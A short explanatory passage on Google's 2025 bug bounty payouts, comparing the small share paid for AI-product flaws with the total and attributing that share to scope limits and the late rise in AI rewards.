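Google's bounty programmes paid a total of $17.1 million in 2025, including over $3.7 million for flaws in the Chrome browser, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. The two-year total for AI products is about 2.5 per cent of that one year's payments. This small share doesn't show that AI flaws are rare, because Google's rules excluded many of the reports that researchers wanted to send. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that bug hunters kept asking for a wider scope. Google also didn't announce higher AI rewards until October 2025, so these totals are a poor guide to what the new programme has paid.
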